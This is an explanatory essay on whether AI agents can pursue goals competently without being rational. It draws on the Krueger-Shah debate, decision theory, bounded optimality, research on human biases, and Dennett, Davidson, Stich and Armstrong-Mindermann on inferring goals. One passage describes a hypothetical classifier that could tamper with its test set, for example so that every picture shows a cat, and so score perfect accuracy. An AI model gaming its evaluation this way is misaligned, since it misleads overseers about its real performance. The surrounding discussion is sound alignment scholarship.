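# Goal-directedness and rationality in AI agents: can an agent pursue goals competently without being rational?

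## What goal-directed, competent and rational mean

Goal-directedness and rationality are properties that researchers ascribe to agents, meaning people, animals or machines that take in information and act on it. A goal-directed agent acts to bring about some outcome. A rational agent has preferences, beliefs and plans that meet certain standards of consistency and good reasoning. People often don't distinguish the two in ordinary talk about each other, since someone who keeps getting what she wants usually seems to reason well. Whether a machine can have one property without the other is an open question, and it matters to AI safety research partly because some proposals for keeping powerful systems under control amount to building them with deliberate gaps in their reasoning.

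The question in this form goes back to an exchange that began in June 2019, when David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, posted *Let's talk about convergent rationality* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. He asked whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, an idea he called the convergent rationality thesis. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, posted a draft summary for his newsletter in the comments. As far as Shah could tell, "rational" in Krueger's post meant the same as "goal-directed".

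Krueger disagreed. He thought goal-directedness was probably one component of rationality, and gave the example of a learning agent with a badly restricted hypothesis space (the set of possible worlds or models the agent can consider). He would call such an agent goal-directed, "but probably not highly rational". Shah answered that he had meant *competently* goal-directed. Krueger thought this missed the point, because the agent could be superhuman at its task despite the restriction. Neither was working from a settled definition. Krueger wrote that the field was "still working on deconfusing rationality itself", and much of the disagreement depends on what one means by the terms.

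### Agents, policies, rewards and utilities

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define an agent as a physical entity that we choose to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. They deliberately require nothing of its internal workings, so it need not plan, reason logically or think at all. Formally, they describe an agent by a function from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next.

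In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward at each step, such a rule is usually called a policy. In the simplest case, it maps the current state of the world to an action, which LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* writes as π: S→A. A utility function, as Russell and Subramanian use the term, assigns a single number to a whole history of states. An agent's value in an environment is the utility of the history its actions produce. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, the agent's value is the average of its values in the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

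"Utility function" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Russell and Subramanian use it for the designer's measure of performance, which is external to the agent and may or may not be represented inside it. In decision theory, it summarises the agent's own preferences. A chess program's designers may judge it by tournament points, for example, while the program compares positions using a different number. A high score on the designer's measure therefore does not by itself show that an agent has preferences.

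### Two players of tic-tac-toe

Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), concludes that searching through possible actions for the one that scores best on some measure of goodness is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. Many humans pursue goals without having such a measure in their brains to consult. And hardly anyone would say that a program has a goal because it searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A.

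So Shah looked at behaviour in new circumstances instead, comparing two tic-tac-toe players. One runs the minimax algorithm. It reads the board and the rules, follows each possible continuation to the end of the game, and scores the endings as wins, draws or losses. It then works backwards to choose a move, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the minimax player. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The table's moves are exactly the ones minimax would choose, so nobody watching ordinary games could tell the two players apart.

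If we reverse the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player reads the new rules, swaps its scores for wins and losses, and still plays optimally. The lookup-table player keeps making the old moves and, in Shah's estimate, will lose to "any opponent with half a brain". A bigger table with entries for both sets of rules would handle this change but fail at the next one, such as a four-by-four board. The players differ in how far their success extends beyond the cases that someone prepared for.

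Shah therefore characterised an agent as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new situations by asking what would best achieve some particular goal. We can predict the minimax player's behaviour under reversed rules just by knowing that it plays to win, whereas we would have to read the table to predict what the lookup-table player does.

The definition needs a limit on what counts as a goal. Otherwise one could say that the table player has the goal of following its table, and every system would qualify. Shah wanted "human well-being" to count and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but admitted that he had no theory of where to draw the line. That gap remains, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) still asks what a goal is and how to distinguish having a goal from merely having the possibility of achieving it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*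 (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does offer a formal measure.

One commenter objected that making the table must have involved a goal, since somebody had to pick those moves out of all the possible ones. Shah agreed, but replied that the goal need not be inside the AI system. That seems right, and it matters for machines that humans train, because a person's goal can shape a system's behaviour in detail and the system may still not pursue that goal once circumstances change.

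It is also unclear why predictions from a system's goal work. They may be precise, or we may know so little about the system that "it will do whatever wins" is our best guess, however poor. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Anyone who knows how it learned can predict that it has never met certain tricks, such as an opponent standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. That prediction is more accurate than the one from the goal. Goal-directedness is a fact about the agent, and not just a result of our ignorance, only if predictions from the goal compare well with predictions made using such inside knowledge.

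### Trying and succeeding

Competence is how well an agent achieves a goal, whatever process produces its behaviour. The lookup-table player is therefore perfectly competent at ordinary tic-tac-toe, though it is not goal-directed. A weak chess player is the opposite case, because he tries to win every game but loses most of them. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its successor AlphaZero, but it would be no less directed at winning.

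The weak player causes some trouble for the predictive account, which asks what would *best* achieve the goal. He does not play the best moves, so his goal alone predicts his moves badly. Adding his limitations, such as what he fails to see, makes the predictions quite good. He will take an undefended queen, block a checkmate if he notices it, and try to win by the new rules if the rules change. But as his play gets worse, the predictions depend more on his limitations and less on his goal, until it becomes debatable whether he is trying to win at all. Some minimum of competence thus seems to be part of having a recognisable goal.

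A competently goal-directed agent has both properties, so it reliably brings about some outcome across varied situations, including ones that nobody prepared it for. How varied the situations must be is a matter of degree, so calling an agent competently goal-directed means little without stating the range of situations.

### What "rational" can require

People who call an agent irrational may be complaining about quite different failures, and an agent can commit one of them without the others.

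The oldest charge of irrationality is that someone fails to take the means to their ends. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and then takes no steps towards it, which makes them instrumentally irrational. Philosophers have narrowed this standard considerably. On the strict version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Each qualification rules out a counterexample. Someone bound for Alaska who refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth need not intend the pain she foresees. A new doctoral student need not intend today to file the final paperwork. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that, with so many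 exemptions, people may very rarely have the chance to be strictly incoherent.

Passing this test does not guarantee success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, when it holds petrol. If she intends to mix it with tonic and drink it, her intentions fit her beliefs, but she will not get a gin and tonic.

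Economists and decision theorists more often mean coherent preferences. The standard statement comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who considered preferences over gambles, where a gamble is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the version that Abram Demski sets out, the theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
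- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with some third gamble C.

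An agent whose preferences meet all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Continuity makes it possible to assign the utilities. Suppose the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. Given the other axioms, the agent must then rank every gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

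Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea breaks transitivity. If she will pay a penny for each swap to a drink she likes better, after three swaps she will have her original drink and three fewer pennies. Completeness, which requires an agent to have a view on every pair of options, is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality governs only the judgements an agent actually holds. Most decision theorists require only that one could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other requirements, transitivity in particular.

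The standards so far apply to preferences at a single moment. Time consistency further requires that the agent's later self still prefer the plan its earlier self made, if nothing unexpected has happened. A man fails this standard if he sets his alarm for six because he wants to run, then at six prefers to sleep though he has learned nothing new. His preferences may still satisfy all four axioms both at bedtime and at six. Shah described a more extreme case, an agent that acts at every moment as though only the next five seconds mattered. Two seconds after making a plan, it takes into account what happens up to second seven, and the plan may no longer look best.

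Rationality also involves forming beliefs soundly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their gambles to be objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, so their theorem doesn't constrain how an agent estimates anything. Sound belief formation requires consistency. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* illustrates inconsistency with a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Sound belief formation also requires responding to evidence, which depends on the hypotheses an agent can consider. An observer who can conceive only of fair coins will learn nothing about the coin from a hundred heads in a row. His beliefs are consistent, but if the coin is biased, they never get closer to the truth about it.

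No human can check all of her beliefs against each other, so some epistemologists doubt that complete consistency is the right norm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. The economist Herbert Simon made a similar complaint about choice in 1955. He wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that is possible for organisms given the information and computing capacity they actually have, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon worked mainly on what he called satisficing, in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset level of aspiration, and then stops.

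Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. They call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually arrives at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still be of little use because it takes 10^50 times too long to choose a move. Having the agent first choose the best computations to run does not remove the difficulty, because that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

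Bounded optimality looks for the best program rather than the best action. Given a machine M, a set of environments E, and a utility function, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run achieves a higher expected utility across E. For example, a machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

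Under Russell and Subramanian's standard, a machine is not at fault for missing a better action that it had no time to find. Suppose a machine has three decision procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline at six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the five-second procedure. It misses the action worth 0.7, which needed one more second than the deadline allowed. A mail-sorting machine fails the standard, however, if it tries to read each address perfectly and jams when the next letter arrives.

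### One agent, several verdicts

Krueger's agent could be, for example, a trading system that outperforms every human trader across a wide range of markets, but whose hypothesis space leaves out whole families of explanation for why prices move. It takes suitable means to its end. If it ranks outcomes by expected profit, its preferences at any moment are complete and transitive. Whether it sticks to its plans depends on how it weighs later profits against earlier ones, which this description doesn't specify. It does badly by the standard of sound belief formation, because there are truths that no amount of evidence could lead it to believe.

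Bounded optimality gives yet another result, which depends on the machine's computing power. If considering more hypotheses would make the system too slow to complete its trades, the best program its machine can run could have the same narrow hypothesis space. If the machine has power to spare, the narrowness may be a defect. The system's profits aren't enough to tell which is true, because even a superhuman program can be worse than one nobody has written.

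No program does better than the lookup-table player in ordinary tic-tac-toe against opponents who never make a mistake, so it is bounded-optimal on any machine with room for the table. Yet it has no evident beliefs that could contradict each other, and no apparent intentions that it could fail to find the means to carry out. One could call it rational, irrational or neither, depending on whether the standard applies to results or to the reasoning behind them.

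## The case that an agent can pursue goals well without being rational

An agent can be better than people at reaching its goals without being better at everything. Krueger wrote that intelligence is "very multi-faceted", and that an AI system could outmanoeuvre people if it were superintelligent in many of those facets, even if they were a small fraction of the total. Such a system could still be significantly less rational than a human. He thought a realistic system of this kind would have serious flaws but be highly competent at strategic skills, think much faster than people, and have different ways of sensing and acting on the world.

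An agent could plausibly pursue goals well without being rational, because competence depends on the task and the opposition. A system that compares ten thousand business plans while its human rival drafts one can misjudge probabilities quite badly and still win, since even a mediocre pick from ten thousand may be better than the rival's only plan. If goal-directedness is just one component of rationality, as Krueger thought, an agent can be highly goal-directed without forming sound beliefs or being time-consistent. He suggested, for instance, that a system that looked only a million years ahead might have time-inconsistent preferences and still be extremely competent.

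Krueger also argued that rationality is "more or less a design choice". Designers can make an agent myopic, so that it ignores the later effects of its actions, or hard-code a false model of its environment or a faulty way of reasoning. He expected machine learning systems to become more intelligent as they got more capacity, computation and information, but not necessarily more rational.

Krueger's example was a program that learns to classify things from labelled examples. Some of its test cases will usually be ambiguous, so skill alone can't bring its accuracy to 100%, but tampering with the test could. If every test picture showed a cat, the program could always answer "cat" and never be wrong. An agent that cared only about accuracy would tamper if it could, but in Krueger's experience ordinary learning algorithms don't, even when they can. One could call the program ignorant of this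 strategy or indifferent to it, and he suggested that one could also call it irrationally blind to it, by construction.

The example is weaker than it looks, because if the program is indifferent to tampering, its goal was never to get a high score by any available means. In that case it has not failed at means-end reasoning, and it may be competent without being goal-directed, like the lookup-table player. The design argument also has a gap, because an agent may not stay competent once its designers build in a flaw. A false model of the environment may make the agent fail in exactly the new situations where a goal-directed agent is supposed to succeed. The argument needs agents that are both successful and irrational. Krueger's obvious candidate was humans, who "certainly seem highly irrational", and he had the impression that intelligence and rationality are only loosely correlated in people.

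### Intelligent people and ordinary biases

Psychologists have measured that correlation. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, count people as rational if they act appropriately given their goals and beliefs, and if their beliefs fit the evidence. In one well-known test item, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, which would make the total £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence, and large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

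Stanovich and West report that scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is only 4% to 12%.

In seven studies, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that cognitive ability did not correlate with many classic biases, including the conjunction effect (judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that it contains), framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). In a further experiment, they showed that ability did help with certain other biases, including probability matching. If 70% of the cards in a shuffled pack are red, someone who guesses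 red 70% of the time will be right about 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time.

Several biases are nearly independent of intelligence in experiments where each participant sees only one version of a problem. Participants who see both wordings of a framing problem get a hint that the two deserve the same answer, and intelligent people may be better at using that hint.

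University students also vary less in intelligence than the general population does, which makes correlations look smaller. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 people with a wide range of ability. It used a statistical method that extracts what several tests have in common, which removes much of each test's measurement error. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54. That is a strong relationship for psychology, but it leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unaccounted for.

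Burgoyne and colleagues used only four rationality tests, and performance on some of them, but not all, reflected a common ability. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz found in *Cognitive abilities and behavioral biases* that people who did well on a three-question reasoning test committed the conjunction fallacy less often but were just as prone to anchoring. So a person can be quite rational by one test and quite irrational by another, and Krueger was right that the correlation is loose, though it's tighter than the early studies suggested.

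However, an intelligence test score is not the same as success in pursuing a goal. We don't yet know whether people who break the rules of rationality get less of what they want.

### What incoherence costs

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the research literature for evidence that incoherent people are worse off for it. The best-known argument that they should be is the money pump, in which the tea drinker lost three pennies by trading in a circle. In 107 articles, they found no demonstration of anyone continually exploiting a real person in this way.

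Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals. Suppose a woman prefers lottery A, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, to lottery B, which offers a low chance of a large one. Yet she would sell A for $3 and would want $5 for B. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and then buy A from her for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less. Of the 1,036 articles they found on reversals, only four tested whether anyone incurred such costs, and the participants mostly learned fast. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of such trading. In another, reversals disappeared in all but two of 54 participants after three rounds. A request to about 1,000 researchers for other examples of costly incoherence produced ten studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look.

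This does not show that incoherence is harmless. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none, and most researchers had never checked. The trading experiments also give some support to Krueger's opponents, because people became more coherent once somebody was taking their money. Incoherence seems safest where nobody is trying to exploit it. Poor decision-making in a broader sense does appear to hurt people, since Burgoyne and colleagues cite research that links it to bankruptcy.

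Raising the financial stakes does not always stop people from making mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four biases, including anchoring and a reliance on intuitive answers. They offered some students nothing for good performance, some the usual laboratory payments and some very large sums. Students offered the very large sums took 40% longer to respond, apparently because they were trying harder, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The lottery players may have improved more because they experienced repeated losses, while these students only faced higher stakes.

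Incoherent beliefs can also be closer to the truth than coherent ones. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, someone gives a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% probability to the claim that it does. These beliefs are coherent, but acting on them would be disastrous. Someone who gives a 99.9% probability to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% probability to the opposite is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but will look for the right treatment.

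There is a little evidence of this outside made-up examples. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. Among 125 academics, almost all of them economists, the consistency of a person's estimates had no correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the men's beliefs did not explain whether they had taken the test, so the study doesn't show that accuracy served them any better than consistency.

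Incoherent people may even do better than coherent ones. Arkes and colleagues knew of one experiment that had tested this. More than 800 people worked through 72 problems, and those who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not, even after the researchers controlled for risk attitudes, household income and success at school. This is a single experiment, though, and money is only a rough measure of whether people got what they wanted.

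A biological model that Arkes and colleagues discuss goes further, because in it the best possible strategy produces intransitive choices. An animal in winter burns one unit of energy per time step, can store up to 40 units, and dies if it runs out. It can feed in three patches:

| Patch | Chance of finding two units of energy | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
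| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal has the best prospects if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. This is probably because the patch it doesn't choose will still be available later. If the other patch is C, the animal can stay in A, the safe patch, until it gets hungry and then go to C. B would refill its reserves too slowly for that, so the animal has to go there earlier.

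A defender of coherent preferences could say that "A, with C as a fallback" and "A, with B as a fallback" are different options, so the agent's preferences are not circular. That seems fair. But then one can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether its preferences are coherent. One also has to know what the agent wants and what it expects to be able to do next.

### How much rationality an agent needs

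The philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought agents need some rationality, even if they can pursue goals well despite many lapses in it. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), the paper on which he based his 1986 book of the same name, he asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all.

Cherniak began with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches where she goes. He can predict that she will run to the photograph because she wants to keep it and believes that fire would destroy it. The trick could not work if people's beliefs and desires had no bearing on what they did. But if only perfectly rational creatures had beliefs and desires, nobody would have any. Cherniak therefore held that an agent with certain beliefs and desires must attempt "some,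 but not necessarily all" of the actions that, by its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires.

He treated inferences the same way. A man who lives below a dam may believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, yet be slow to conclude that the dam will break. But if the man never drew any useful conclusion from anything he supposedly believed, there would be no point in saying that he believed it. An agent must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given its beliefs and desires. Otherwise a creature that moved at random would qualify as an agent, since it would eventually do something that fit any given belief.

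No finite creature can be perfectly logical. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even with twenty billion years, it could not finish checking 138 independent beliefs for contradictions. Trying to be perfectly logical would also be foolish, because someone who spent the day deducing every trivial consequence of her beliefs would have no time left to get away from a failing dam.

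The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked how anyone could set a standard below perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak replied that the standard depends on the creature's psychology, specifically which inferences it finds easy and which beliefs it has in mind together. A man who is thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger his landlord and that he is playing it ought to conclude that he will anger his landlord. If he hasn't yet connected the two thoughts, missing that conclusion is a smaller failure.

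Cherniak's conditions are requirements for having desires at all, so they don't show that a minimally rational agent would be good at getting what it wants. An agent can meet them and still be far from fully rational. They also fit Krueger's view that goal-directedness is a component of rationality, since an agent whose actions never served its desires would have no recognisable goals. Levin disputes even this minimum, arguing in *Must Reasons be Rational?* that beliefs and desires can make sense of a creature's behaviour even if it does not act on principles that generally get things right.

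### Goals with constraints

An agent's flaws make its goal hard to infer from its behaviour, which was the problem the weak chess player posed for Shah's definition. A writer on LessWrong gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap full of sugar water. Wanting sugar explains the wasp's behaviour reasonably well, but wanting to be in the trap explains it better, since the wasp ends up there. The writer proposes explaining behaviour by a goal plus the constraints on the agent, and building up the explanation in layers.

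In the wasp example, the observer starts with the world as they understand it, where a wasp that enters the trap will almost certainly not get out. They then describe how the wasp's picture of the world differs in that it overestimates its chances of escape. Next, they specify the wasp's goal of bringing food back to the nest, with a greater reward for more nutritious food. They can add limits on what the wasp knows, such as where the food is, and on its reasoning, such as a poor idea of how much it can carry. Finally, they work out what an agent with this goal and these limits would do, and compare that with what the wasp does. Such an agent would fly into the trap after the sugar, so the observer need not suppose that the wasp wants to be trapped.

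The LessWrong writer illustrates limits on reasoning with two chess programs that both play to win, Deep Blue and the much weaker Shallow Green. Deep Blue searches further ahead and judges the positions it finds better, whereas a simpler program might only count the pieces on each side. Shallow Green also treats its two knights as different pieces. It has some winning endgames stored in memory, but if it reaches one with the other knight on the board, it may not recognise the position and could even lose.

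An agent can also seem irrational because it can't see a difference that an observer can. Suppose that poisonous berries are worth −100 to an animal and sweet ones +2, but the animal can't tell them apart. If a fraction *p* of the berry plants are poisonous, the average value of eating from one is

−100*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 102*p*,

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1/51. So if even one plant in fifty is poisonous, the animal should leave all the berries alone. To an observer who can tell them apart, it is passing up the best food available.

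The animal is hardly irrational, since it makes the right choice given what it can perceive. Shallow Green is a better example for Krueger because it has the winning moves in memory but fails to use them, though it is also not very competent. The account explains how an agent can have a goal despite its flaws, but not whether such an agent can also do well. To answer that, we have to return to the evidence about people.

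The obvious objection is that anything can be made to look goal-directed if we are free to add constraints. For example, we could say that a stone at the bottom of a hill wants to be at the top but falsely believes it is already there.

The account deals with this by penalising complicated explanations. "Stones stay where they are" predicts the same behaviour without a goal or a false belief, so it is the better explanation. One can also credit any agent with the goal of doing exactly what it did, as with the tic-tac-toe table, but that goal is as complex as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The LessWrong writer conjectures that a simple goal can also explain any behaviour if one makes the agent's world model, ignorance or faulty reasoning complicated enough, and expects this to add a very similar amount of complexity. The wasp's mistake about traps is simple by comparison, and the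 same mistake explains the behaviour of any number of wasps.

The penalty can't always single out one explanation. The LessWrong writer acknowledges Stuart Armstrong's point that one can split any explanation into a goal and a planner that turns goals into actions. A program that aims to win and picks the best moves behaves exactly like one that aims to lose and picks the worst moves for that aim. Turning one explanation into the other takes only a couple of minus signs, so they are about equally simple. The writer concluded that one probably can't measure goal-directedness by looking at each explanation in isolation, and had not yet decided how to combine the equally good ones.

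With an artificial agent, we may have evidence beyond its behaviour. Designers who deliberately limit a system in the ways Krueger described know what they built, and they can describe the constraint very briefly, as in "it ignores everything after the next step". Flaws that nobody chose, such as those a system picks up in training, have no ready description. Anyone who wants to say that the system is pursuing a goal despite such flaws has to find a short description of them.

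## The case that competent pursuit of goals already is rationality

Shah doubted that Krueger had drawn a real distinction. Krueger wrote that a system need not be very rational to be dangerous, because it could just be a very powerful optimiser. Shah asked how a powerful optimiser could fail to be rational. He also said that one superintelligent but oddly limited system sounded "both rational and competently goal-directed" to him.

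Shah tended to see an unusual preference where Krueger saw irrationality. Shah could imagine people who badly want to win one Olympic medal and care much less about further ones, or who want to be the youngest person to achieve something. An athlete who trains obsessively for years and quits the day after her first gold seems erratic only if we assume she wanted as many medals as possible. Shah was willing to count even an absurdly short planning horizon as a weird preference, except in agents whose horizon keeps moving.

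It is easy to construct an argument that competently pursuing goals and being rational are the same thing, though Shah didn't set one out in full. Suppose a system breaks some rule of good reasoning. If it achieves less of what it is after as a result, it is less competent than it could be, and we can criticize it for that without mentioning rationality. If breaking the rule wouldn't make it achieve less in any situation it could face, it has no obvious reason to follow the rule.

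This argument works best for perfect agents. A trading system that beats every human but misses some profits isn't perfectly competent, but Krueger only needed agents that are more competent than their rivals. It also helps to know which rule a system breaks. Two traders with equal profits may fail in different markets, one because it can't consider certain explanations and the other because it reacts too slowly, and we can't tell which is which from their past profits.

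### Assuming rationality in order to predict

Shah's view has further support from an older argument that we can't find out what an agent wants unless we assume it is rational.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. She could work through the program's instructions (the design stance) or trace the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics (the physical stance), but the best programs of the time were already too complex for either approach. Her best hope was to work out the most rational move for the computer, given its goals, the rules and its information about the game. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires and acted on them sensibly.

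Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to some goals and constraints. He thought the chess computer's rationality was "pinched and artificial" because the machine could only play chess. But he argued that beliefs and desires are useless for predicting behavior unless we assume some rationality of this kind. If a mouse sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right, we expect it to go right. We are assuming that the mouse connects its belief that there is a cat on the left with its belief that it had better not go where the cat is. If it might believe both things and go left anyway, knowing its beliefs would not help us predict what it will do.

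We can make such predictions without knowing how an agent works. Dennett was willing to bet that more than 900 of 1,000 American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to, whatever their brains were like.

Shah defines an agent as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour from what would best achieve some goal, which is close to the intentional stance. Such an agent does roughly what a rational agent with that goal would do, so the definition almost guarantees means-end rationality. It doesn't do the same for sound belief formation, because predictions from the intentional stance take the agent's information as given, including any misinformation.

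When such a prediction fails, according to Dennett, we first suppose that the person didn't hear us, doesn't speak English, or cares about different things, before concluding that they are irrational. We stop predicting from beliefs and desires and go back to predicting from the agent's design only if the failures accumulate. He compared this to the way an asylum attendant manages a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

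Donald Davidson, another philosopher, defended a stronger claim. W. V. Quine had advised translators that if a foreign speaker seems to be saying something startlingly false, the translation is probably wrong. For example, if a speaker of an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever it rains, "It is raining" is obviously a better translation than "It is dry", which would make him wrong every time he said it. Davidson thought that all interpretation works like this, because we can't work out what someone means, believes and wants unless we assume that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. People call this the principle of charity, a name Davidson considered a misnomer because interpreters have to make the assumption.

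If Davidson was right, we could never have good reason to say that an agent has goals but is completely irrational. That doesn't rule out Krueger's agent, which could be largely rational and still have a serious flaw.

### People who are bad at sums

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (2011) argues that Dennett misdescribes how we deal with ordinary mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change, we assume that he isn't very good at sums yet. On Dennett's account, we would first suspect that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is trying to cheat. Similarly, an astronaut may see an asteroid through the window and forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. We understand what he believed and wanted, and also that he reasoned badly.

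Stich adds that if only ideally rational creatures could have beliefs, research on human reasoning errors would make no sense, because the psychologists who do it describe people as drawing the wrong conclusions from their beliefs.

In Stich's own account, we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal. He imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data implied that the plant was in danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, so we excuse him. Otto, a more junior employee, has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He says he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We don't believe him, because we can't imagine making that mistake, and we start looking for a hidden motive.

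This works less well for machines. We know what it is like to be bad at sums, but not what it is like to treat two knights as different kinds of piece, as Shallow Green does. If understanding an agent's mistakes depends on being able to imagine making them, an AI system could have flaws that make its goals very hard for us to infer.

Dennett also argued that natural selection makes creatures broadly rational, at least in their usual surroundings. Stich replies that false beliefs can be more useful than true ones. He thinks an animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will believe that many harmless foods are poisonous, and may live longer because of it. This seems to support Krueger, since the animal stays alive by forming beliefs unsoundly.

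But Stich's animal may avoid all those foods because it thinks they aren't worth the risk, rather than because it believes they are all poisonous. An animal that left all the berries alone in the earlier example because it knew the odds would behave in exactly the same way.

### A perfect cake lover or a hopeless salad lover

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It examines what an observer can learn about a person's goals from behaviour alone, without knowing how rational the person is. To make the task as easy as possible, it assumes the observer knows the person's full policy.

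Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner *p* takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The observer knows the person's policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π.

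For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy, so every reward function can be matched to the observed behaviour.

Suppose that a woman always takes cake when someone offers her a choice of cake or salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Cake +1, salad −1 | She likes cake and chooses perfectly |
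| Picks the worst option | Cake −1, salad +1 | She likes salad and always chooses wrongly |
| Picks cake whatever the reward | 0 for both | She wants neither and takes cake anyway |

The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, like the program that aims to lose and picks the worst moves for losing. This works for any agent. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then −*p*, given −*R*, does what *p* would do with −(−*R*), which is *R*, so −*p* with −*R* behaves the same as *p* with *R* in every state.

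The obvious remedy is again to prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so a program that generates a fitting pair needs to be only slightly longer to generate the policy too. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.

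But one can also build a planner-reward pair from the policy with very little code. One such pair combines a planner that always returns the policy with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are about as simple as any pair could be, but they are useless as accounts of what someone wants.

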